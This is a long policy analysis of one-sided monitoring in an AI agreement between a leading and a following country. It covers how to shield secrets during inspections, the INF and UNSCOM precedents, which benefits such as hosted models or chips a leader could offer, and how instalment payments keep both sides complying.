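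| Site security | Break in or plant spying equipment | Managed access | Inspectors remember what they see |
| Locations of targets | Sabotage or bomb the most important sites | A sealed list of sites | Large sites are visible anyway |

Weights are the easiest secret to protect because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it out through a channel limited to 1 megabyte a day would take about 5,500 years. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut that to almost 1,400 years. Even at 1 gigabyte a day, the uncompressed model would take five and a half years.

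These figures assume that data can leave only through the channel. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so guards would have to search everyone who leaves and keep inspectors' own computers out of the building.

A limit on data does almost nothing to protect research methods. The main idea behind a new training technique may fit on one page, or about 3,000 bytes, and the same channel could carry more than 300 such pages a day. An inspector could also remember the idea.

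The leader has to keep its methods from people who would pass them on. One tool for this is an information barrier, a device that examines something secret and reveals only whether it meets an agreed condition. The neutral computing site for re-running training samples could work this way. If it released one yes-or-no result for each of 380 checks in a year, its total output would be 48 bytes.

The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so inspectors who could write their own questions might gradually work out one of the leader's secret methods.

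A person has to read the code to decide whether a new kind of research is allowed, so a barrier is not enough. The best protection is to choose readers who do not work for the follower. The agreement could also ban these readers from working for any AI developer for a few years afterwards.

Managed access means inspection under rules that let inspectors check a claim while sensitive items stay hidden. The operator might cover screens, close off control rooms and lead inspectors along an agreed route. Two hours' notice would give the operator enough time to do this, but far too little to remove thousands of racks of chips. Managed access therefore works well for counting chips, but it is less useful in a laboratory, where inspectors may need to read the sensitive material itself.

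The list of chip locations is sensitive because the follower could use it to choose targets to attack. The leader could keep the list secret by giving the follower only a digital fingerprint of it. The follower would then choose entries at random, and the leader would reveal only those chips' locations. If the leader changed the list afterwards, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

In the running example, 600 random checks among 10 million chips would almost certainly reveal any site with 100,000 chips, which satellites can find anyway. The checks would have only about a 6% chance of revealing a particular site with 1,000 chips, but repeating them monthly for a year would raise that chance to about 50%.

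### Votkinsk and Magna

The best-documented attempt to inspect a rival's factory without exposing its secrets began in 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years.

American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plants.

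In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to narrower procedures that both governments considered safe.

The main technical problem was distinguishing the two missiles inside their canisters. Their first stages were similar, but the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres. American inspectors used an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of the second stage as missiles left on railway wagons. Much like an information barrier, the system checked for a banned missile without revealing the rest of the permitted one. Inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year.

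At Magna, the equipment was simpler. Soviet inspectors checked the larger cargoes with a measuring tape and a rod, and between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the gates each week. The Americans had built a double fence two miles long around the plant and trained its employees in security. American escorts accompanied the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the escorts' commander put it in a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

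The United States also took precautions outside the plant. Before the first team arrived, it rejected eight proposed Soviet inspectors as suspected spies, seven of whom would have lived near Magna. The treaty did not require it to give a reason. The Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988) reported that officials worried an inspector could modify store-bought electronics in his private quarters and use them to eavesdrop. At first, Soviet inspectors could travel no more than 31 miles from their housing, according to the Deseret News, though the United States later let them see more of Utah with an escort.

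The most serious dispute was about the X-ray machine. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way the Americans stored its data. On 1 March they refused to let the inspectors scan a missile. Both sides agreed to keep the wagon carrying it in a building under American observation, but on 9 March the Soviets moved it out, and two more wagons left without a scan. The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month they had changed the procedures and the machine was running, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

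Two features of the treaty helped to contain the dispute. First, inspectors had another method that did not depend on the machine, and they used it to look inside the first missile's canister. Second, the other side had its own inspectors at a plant in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, almost every right in the treaty was reciprocal, so what happened at one plant affected the other. Under one-sided monitoring, the follower would host no inspectors from the leader, so it could not threaten to treat them worse.

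The inspections lasted until May 2001, which shows that rivals can monitor a sensitive factory for years with limited access. But the treaty banned a large object that had to leave through a gate. The same approach would work well for tracking chips in and out of a data centre, but badly for a training method that an employee can explain in conversation.

### Espionage during the inspections in Iraq

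The inspections in Iraq were closer to one-sided monitoring, although Iraq accepted them only after losing the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq was destroying its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for espionage in two ways.

In the first operation, the inspectors themselves carried commercial equipment in 1996 and 1997 that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which was meant to reveal how Iraq was hiding its weapons from them.

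The second was apparently secret even from UNSCOM. Technicians had installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to a Washington Post report cited in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment, which intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. An American official told the reporter Barton Gellman that the intelligence agencies wanted their own access because UNSCOM might not continue.

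The American government confirmed the first operation but disputed what the spying was for. Officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). When the second operation became public, a White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not comment on whether it had kept the commission uninformed (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

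Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the service that both protected him and hid the weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting the regime, while American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. A follower could make the same mistake if the leader refused to open a laboratory. The agreement should therefore specify other evidence that the leader can offer when it refuses access, such as a re-run at the neutral computing site.

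The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission at the end of 1999. A UN panel, quoted by the Acronym Institute, had recommended that the relationship between inspectors and intelligence agencies "should be one-way only". Governments could give the new commission information but could not expect any in return. Under the United Nations plan for the commission, its staff would be international civil servants from as many countries as possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The new inspectors had only a few months in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, too little time to show whether the rules worked.

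The one-way rule would suit a one-sided AI agreement. The follower could tell an outside inspectorate about a suspicious site, and the inspectorate would tell the follower only whether the leader had complied.

Choosing inspectors from third countries solves only part of the problem, because they might give in to pressure from the leader, or the follower's spies might recruit one of them. The United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM even though it was a UN body, and an inspectorate with access to every frontier laboratory would be a more valuable target.

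### Who can trust the equipment

The hidden antennas in Iraq give the leader good reason to examine any device that the follower brings into a data centre. The follower's concern is that a device from the leader could report compliance whatever the chips were doing. Building the equipment together does not remove these risks, because either country could plant a backdoor, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues identify in joint projects.

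The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, offers two solutions. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or it can supply the aircraft itself. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, the machine and its operating procedures. The system did not begin regular work until March 1990, 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. The risk of a similar delay is another reason to approve the equipment before an AI agreement begins.

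Simple devices are easier to trust than complex ones. A passive optical splitter, for example, copies the light in a network cable and contains no electronics that could alter the signal. Each country could connect its own computer to the splitter and calculate fingerprints of the traffic. The leader would check that the follower's computer sent out only fingerprints. That computer would still receive everything in the cable, so it would have to stay in the building, even for repairs.

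Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable areas for joint research between rivals. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

### Accepting some leakage

AI Frontiers is less concerned that inspections will expose secrets. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. Governments can bribe or threaten employees and hack into networks. AI Frontiers argues that if rivals can already steal most secrets, inspectors with broad access will not reveal much more, so governments need not wait years for equipment that protects every secret.

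The argument is reasonable for the reciprocal inspections that AI Frontiers proposes, in which both countries lose some secrets and both can see whether the other is racing. Under one-sided monitoring, only the leader would lose secrets, and they would go to the country with the most to learn from them.

The effect of leaks depends on their size. In the simple version of Gan's model, inspections that increased diffusion by a quarter would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 10.7, and doubling diffusion would cut it to 8.2. Both are still above the 6.9-month minimum for an agreement. In the running example, the catch-up time is only 8.6 months, so leaks that saved the follower more than 1.7 months would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Smaller leaks would give the leader a reason to demand closer checks on the follower, which would make the monitoring less one-sided.

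Leaks about sites are harder to dismiss. AI Frontiers suggests that if a country refused inspection, its rival could still slow it down by poisoning its training data or sabotaging its chips. Inspectors who had learned the layout of the leader's networks would make such attacks easier. If inspections were reciprocal, both countries might hold back because both would be vulnerable, but one-sided monitoring would expose only the leader.

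Rough methods work well for counting chips and watching gates, which reveals little about research, but they are a poor choice for laboratories if the inspectors work for the follower. An outside inspectorate could use broad access there if the leader accepted the risk of an occasional leak.

The leader could also stop guarding knowledge that it would want the follower to have. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accident would have endangered both countries. The leader may be able to share some AI safety methods for the same reason, but not those that also make models more capable, such as training on human feedback, one of the best-known safety techniques.

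## Choosing which benefits to offer

Safety methods are one of several things a leader could share with a follower. Whether the leader needs to offer anything depends on which country the agreement leaves worse off, and under one-sided monitoring that is often the leader.

### Who has to pay whom

Both countries gain something even without a payment. The follower learns how fast the leader's systems are improving, including unreleased ones, and has less reason to fear a sudden leap. The leader gets time for safety research, and can use it without losing its lead if the follower accepts limits too.

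Gan's example gives a rough idea of how these gains compare with the burden of monitoring. Before subtracting that burden, each country gets 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race. Suppose each country bears the burden of inspections on its own territory, and inspectors watch the leader twice as closely as the follower, at 0.064 and 0.032 findings a month. The burden on the leader is then about 1.73, which leaves it 0.23 worse off than in a race. The burden on the follower is 0.86, so it keeps a gain of 0.64. A transfer from the follower to the leader worth between 0.23 and 0.64 would leave both better off.

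If only the leader slowed down, it would have a stronger claim to benefits in return. In the same example, a country that waits while the other advances ends up 0.4 worse off than in a race, and its rival ends up 2.2 better off. A leader that considers its own next systems dangerous might accept less, because slowing down would also make it safer.

If China is the follower, it can offer things more useful than money. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported in May 2026 that Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and motors, were about 50% below their level before China restricted them. Rare earths and AI chips were both on the agenda of that month's summit, although the two governments did not trade one for the other. China could also accept light checks on its chips, which would give the leader information it cannot easily get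 elsewhere.

When the leader asks the follower for a larger sacrifice, the leader becomes the one offering benefits. A follower that stops buying chips or ends its frontier training may be giving up its only chance to catch up. It would want something that makes second place tolerable, and the leader's AI is the obvious thing to offer. But a follower that expects to be rewarded for slowing down has a reason to speed up first so that it can demand more. The parties could reduce this problem by basing the benefits on the chips and models the follower had on a date before the talks began.

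### Six kinds of benefit

| Benefit | Value to the follower | Added risk | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to an earlier model | A working service that needs no chips of its own | The follower trains its own models on the answers | Yes, almost at once |
| Weights of an earlier model | A model it can run and adapt without permission | The follower removes the safeguards and studies the design | No |
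| Chips for civilian use at declared sites | More computing power for companies and public services | Operators switch the chips to training | Only by refusing replacements |
| A share of AI income | Money it can spend on anything | It buys chips or weapons | Future payments only |
| Safety and defensive tools | Fewer accidents and fewer successful cyberattacks | Some tools also make models more capable | Future updates only |
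| Seats in a joint institution | Information and a say in decisions | Leaks and deadlock | Yes, at a political cost |

Hosted access keeps the weights on the leader's servers. The leader can count the follower's requests, refuse dangerous ones and limit the total. The limit would slow distillation, but the leader could not rule it out, because requests made to train another model can look like ordinary ones.

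The most useful benchmarks for chips come from American sales to the Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put the buyers on course to build frontier-scale data centres. In the running example, the follower could add about 1 million chips before a joint pause stopped working at Gan's prices, so a gift of 400,000 would use up about 40% of that margin.

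Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend dividing the chips among several companies, requiring regular reports on the chips' location, and forbidding resale without permission. Their main sanction is to refuse future export licences, which matters because buyers need to replace AI chips after three to five years. That may work for a long commercial relationship, but an agreement of a year or two would end before the chips needed replacing.

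Even if the supplied chips may only serve civilian customers, they can free the follower's own chips for research. Suppose the follower uses half of its 1 million chips for customers and half for research, and the leader supplies another 500,000 for customers. The follower can then move its own 500,000 customer chips to research without breaking the rule. This doubles its research compute, which under Gan's assumption speeds up its research by about 41%. Hosted access has the same effect on a smaller scale whenever it replaces a service that the follower was running itself. Either way, the leader would need to know how the follower was using its existing chips as well as the new ones.

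Income is the easiest benefit to count but the hardest to restrict, because the follower could spend it on more chips. If the leader's companies earned $100 billion a year from AI (an invented figure) and passed on 1%, the follower would receive $1 billion. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a server with eight H200 chips cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market at the end of October 2026. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 8,900 chips, or less than 1% of the follower's stock. Payments of tens of billions of dollars could increase that stock substantially.

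The leader can sometimes share a defensive tool's results without sharing the tool. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it limited access to the model to about 200 organisations. A leader could send the follower the patches and keep the model. Hospitals and banks in both countries often run the same software, so both countries would benefit. The timing would matter, because anyone with a list of vulnerabilities can attack unpatched systems.

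A seat in a joint institution could mean helping to choose the tests for new models, receiving regular briefings or sitting on the inspectorate's board. These are small concessions for the leader, and they give the follower information it wants anyway. A veto over the leader's next training run would be a much larger concession. The joint frontier laboratory proposed in Lawfare would be one too, because its Chinese staff would learn the leader's methods by working there.

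### How old a shared model can be

The follower can already download open-weight models, so a shared model has to beat those or offer something they lack. If open-weight models trail the best released model by about four months, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a shared model loses value quickly as it ages.

| Months since release | Points behind the best released model | Compared with the best open-weight model |
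|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7 points better |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 points better |
| 4 | 4.7 | Equal |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.3 points worse |
| 12 | 14.0 | 9.3 points worse |

In the running example, the follower is six months behind the leader's best systems, released or not. If the leader uses each model in-house for two months before releasing it, open-weight models are also six months behind. A shared model would then be better than anything the follower already has only if its training ended less than six months ago.

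Newer weights also shorten the time the follower needs to catch up. The simple version of Gan's model can be set to reproduce the running example's catch-up time of 8.6 months. If the leader then hands over weights that halve the gap, the catch-up time falls to 5.1 months. A joint pause at Gan's prices requires a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months, which corresponds to weights about 4.4 months old, so the leader could offer only weights between 4.4 and six months old. Even the newest of these would be less than 2 points better than what the follower has, which is smaller than the error in a typical index score.

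This calculation extends Gan's work and assumes that the gap shrinks in proportion to the age of the shared model. The leader could share newer weights with a weaker follower. If the follower had a catch-up time of 12 months, as in Gan's baseline, the weights could be as little as 2.3 months old. In the running example, though, weights are a poor benefit to offer, because any model new enough to be worth much would shorten the catch-up time too far. Hosted access is more flexible, since the leader can switch the model off when inspectors find a breakout, leaving the follower with only what it had distilled.

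A rule based on a model's age can also fail badly during a pause. If the leader trains nothing new for a year, a rule requiring it to share weights after 12 months would give away its best model. A safer rule would require any shared model to stay a fixed distance behind the leader's best on an agreed set of tests.

An older model can still be valuable because of the compute and support that come with it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs at least 25 H100s just to hold one copy in memory, and serving millions of people takes many copies. If the model is hosted, the host supplies those chips. Support can include engineers who adapt the model to a local language or to a hospital's records.

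Companies also want to know that they can legally keep using a model after they have built a product on it. An older model may offer more of this assurance than a new one, because governments have less reason to restrict it. A year-old model with guaranteed access, chips and support could be worth more to a hospital than a better one that might become unavailable next month.

### What existing proposals ask in return

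The best-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), is loosely inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation system. The United States and its allies would lead a group of countries that commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI, and keeping dangerous systems away from countries outside the group. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments.

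O'Keefe suggests that recipients choose from a list that includes subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, dedicated inference capacity, training for local experts, and cash. He also wants recipients to help design the offer from the start, partly because many developing countries think nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. His main worry about benefits is that a country could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights. Hosted models and dedicated inference capacity largely avoid this problem if the servers stay outside the recipient's territory.

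*Chips for Peace* would require more of recipients than one-sided monitoring would. Recipients would accept safety rules and limits on what they pass on to others, whereas a one-sided agreement puts most of the obligations on the country sharing its AI. But members, including the United States, could also face inspections by an international organisation or reviews by one another. If China joined, it would gain a way to check American compliance. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, though he thinks the plan would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. In that case, membership might be the most valuable benefit on offer.

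*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes chips the central incentive. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would put pressure on countries that depend on imports, but less on China, which now gets more of its compute from Huawei than from Nvidia.

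The American government wrote a similar bargain into law with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy nothing, and most of the world was in between. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, which would probably have left it about a year behind the frontier. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

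*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework: Balancing Access and Safety*, published in December 2025, comes from the same Oxford initiative as the earlier *Verification for International AI Governance*.

### The H200 sales

The best recent test of chips as a benefit is the American decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200. President Donald Trump announced it in December 2025, and the Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

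- Sales to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number sold to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow screening and other compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

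These terms show that a government can write detailed conditions for sharing hardware within a few weeks. Offering the H200 was also the hardware equivalent of offering an older AI model. Trump's administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips, and the H200 is two generations behind the company's leading Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

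Delivery was much slower. By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not shipped any, The Next Web reported. In July, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

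By then, the main obstacle was opposition from Chinese officials, who wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference and worried about depending on American suppliers. CNA, citing unnamed sources, reported that in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The number in storage is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended in October, which would be only $4,000 for each stored chip. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in other quarters, or the estimate may be too high.

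The US licensed far more chips than were delivered. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee found the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked for 3.4 million. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 and got 75,000. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, delivering all 879,000 approved chips would have nearly doubled the follower's stock in the running example.

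On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. American policy still allows China to buy them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days later that he did not expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

An AI agreement could easily have the same trouble. About eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first deliveries under Chinese licences, and a joint pause in the running example lasts only about six. Chips would be useful as a benefit only if they were in place before the pause began. The case also shows that a follower's companies and its government can value the same benefit very differently. Chinese companies were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers while their government kept hundreds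 of thousands of the chips out.

### Losing access to a hosted model

Hosted access can start without a shipping delay, but the leader can end it just as quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the American government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

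Anthropic said officials were concerned that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it for cyberattacks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had not received a detailed written explanation. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access returned around 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

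This is encouraging for a leader that wants a benefit it can withdraw. But Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone, including Americans, because it did not try to separate its users by nationality. A leader might hesitate to punish a violation if that meant cutting off its own customers. It could avoid this problem by giving the follower a separate service, with its own servers and accounts.

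The episode shows the risk to the follower of making hospitals or factories depend on a model that another government can switch off, whatever that government has promised. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A follower might reasonably prefer an older model with guaranteed notice before access ends. Thirty days' notice would give its users time to switch to an open-weight model, and the leader could still cut off access immediately if inspectors confirmed a breakout.

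### Offering hosted chips for a freeze on new ones

In the running example, the most useful trade may be to give the follower hosted computing power in exchange for freezing its stock of chips. After about six months of a joint pause, the follower's growing stock would cut its catch-up time from 8.6 months to the 6.9-month minimum. If its research compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay near 8.6 months, and a secret advance by the follower would no longer limit how long the agreement could last. The leader's growing stock could still limit it, by letting the leader break out faster.

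Under Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, the follower would give up 1 million new chips in the first half-year. To replace them all, the leader would have to host 1 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of its stock. It could offer fewer if it covered only the growth in the follower's customer demand. Offering more than this growth requires would free the follower's existing chips for research and undo much of the freeze. The leader would run the hosted chips at its own sites, allow only inference on them, and stop the service if the follower bought new chips.

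American policy has moved in the opposite direction. A rule released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit can apply to several linked data centres together. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than a century to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Even 50,000 would take 19 months, so the government could license far more hosted capacity without making it possible to complete a run of that size quickly.

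The new rule could help administer such a benefit. It requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, and it also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Records kept to comply with the rule would help the leader measure how much hosted computing power the follower was using.

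Beijing might value an offer of hosted computing capacity. It kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, but its commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the new export rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The ministry may have been objecting to American controls in general, but if it was defending rented computing in particular, hosted capacity could be a better offer than a larger allowance of chips.

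## Making the exchange hold over time

Trading hosted computing power for a freeze on new chips works only if both countries still want the trade months later. The leader can stop providing the benefit once the follower has stopped racing, and the follower can start racing again once it has chips or cash that it can keep. No court can make either country continue. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both countries would gain from the deal, but neither can rely on the other's promise, so each needs a reason to continue at every stage.

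### A bargain backed by the threat of a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower gives up the pursuit of one powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy. The paper is a July 2022 draft labeled "preliminary", and its web page at the Centre for the Governance of AI lists no newer version.

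The model divides time into periods. In its main example, each period runs as follows:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A country that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both countries, at an expected cost of 0.25 to each.
3. Each discovery by the country in front has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The winner then gains 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4.
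4. The country with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

An ordinary discovery is also worth 0.9 to the leader in each period if only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each country if both have it.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between the two countries stays the same. The leader keeps its newest work, including the final breakthrough, which takes 25 periods on average to reach. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does research, the agreement ends for good and both countries race. If both comply, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

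Sharing technology can sustain a deal where money fails, because a follower that takes money and stops research falls further behind each year. As the gap grows, the threat of a race worries the leader less, so it will pay less and may eventually stop. The follower can foresee this and would start racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal never begins. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, since the follower could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough that it can still credibly threaten to race. Stafford and Trager find this advantage when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. Under other conditions money works just as well, and sometimes only money works.

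The follower also has to be the right distance behind. In the example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader would probably win a race, so it sees no need to share.

Other values give a wider range or remove the upper limit. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race. Higher stakes can help, because if the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the bargain at any distance but the leader would never offer it. The model measures the gap in discoveries, so we can't tell from it whether a six-month lead is in the workable range.

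Neither country needs to see everything the other does. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret but may still prefer not to, because research costs money, the breakthrough may be far away and an accident would expose the project. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one item on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has had bad luck may run out of things to share, and the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Each extension hides only one country's activity, and Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some verification, at least enough to detect large-scale cheating.

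### When the leader is the one that slows down

One-sided monitoring reverses the main roles in this model, because the leader is the one that holds back. A follower that had also paused could threaten to resume, but one that is already racing would need something else to withhold, such as payments, rare earths or access to its own chip records. If the follower breaks its promise, the leader can return to full speed. The follower's dependence on the leader's promise is therefore the harder problem, and inspection can only reveal that the leader has broken it.

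A pause also changes which benefits work best. A leader that has paused makes no new discoveries, so it soon runs out of older ones to share. If it starts two discoveries ahead and hands over one each quarter, its lead is gone in six months. Money and hosted access become more attractive, since the gap in capability no longer grows while the follower makes no progress. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a follower without teaching it how the technology works. It suits a pause better than their main bargain does, although the leader's growing stock of chips still weakens the follower's threat over time.

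A slowdown could also preserve both countries' threats if the parties measured the follower's pace every quarter and set the leader's limit to match it, which would keep the gap constant. The follower would then have less reason to speed up, because the leader could speed up too. But measuring the follower's pace would require closer checks than counting its chips.

What the follower learns from inspections could also make it more or less willing to race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a country that learns it is far behind may give up, and one that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to catch up. But a follower that discovers the leader's unreleased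 systems are barely better than its own may decide the race is worth trying to win. The parties should expect a dangerous moment when the first full inspection report arrives, and should agree on the follower's limits beforehand.

### What future instalments are worth

Suppose a country receives a benefit b every quarter for as long as it complies. It values a benefit next quarter at 95% of the same benefit today, which makes its discount factor 0.95. Just after one payment, all the later ones together are worth

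0.95b + 0.95²b + 0.95³b + … = 0.95b / (1 − 0.95) = 19b

If the country loses all of these by cheating, it will comply only if its one-time gain from cheating is less than 19b. The same calculation applies to both countries, with b standing for what each gets from the agreement.

A fixed end date cuts the figure sharply. With N payments left, the total is 19b(1 − 0.95ᴺ).

| Situation | Value of future benefits |
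|---|---|
| No end date | 19b |
| No end date, but a 10% chance of collapse each quarter | 5.9b |
| No end date, but each payment is worth 10% less than the last | 5.9b, falling by 10% each quarter |
| Eight payments left | 6.4b |
| Four payments left | 3.5b |
| Two payments left | 1.9b |
| No payments left | 0 |

If a country could gain 5b by cheating, it would comply at first, while eight payments were still to come. Once only five remain, they are worth 4.3b, so the country gains more by cheating. The other country can do the same calculation and may stop paying earlier, and that possibility makes the remaining payments worth even less.

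A shrinking lead has a similar effect when the benefit is access to the leader's models, because the follower has less use for them as its own get closer in capability. If each payment is worth 10% less than the one before, the total falls below 5b after two quarters. The follower's gain from cheating may also be rising, because it is nearer to catching up.

Slow detection weakens the incentive further, because a cheater keeps receiving payments until inspectors find out. If detection takes a year, a cheater in the open-ended deal loses 15.5b, but one with eight payments left loses only 2.9b.

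A joint pause in the running example lasts about six months, enough for two quarterly payments, so instalments alone would deter cheating only if the gain from it were 1.9b or less. A third party could also hold a closing payment of 4.3b and release it with the last instalment, in which case a country that could gain 5b by cheating would do better to comply until the end. The parties could also extend the agreement by one quarter every quarter, so that eight payments always lie ahead and the incentive stays at 6.4b. They could not do this indefinitely, because compute growth eventually makes the agreement unworkable.

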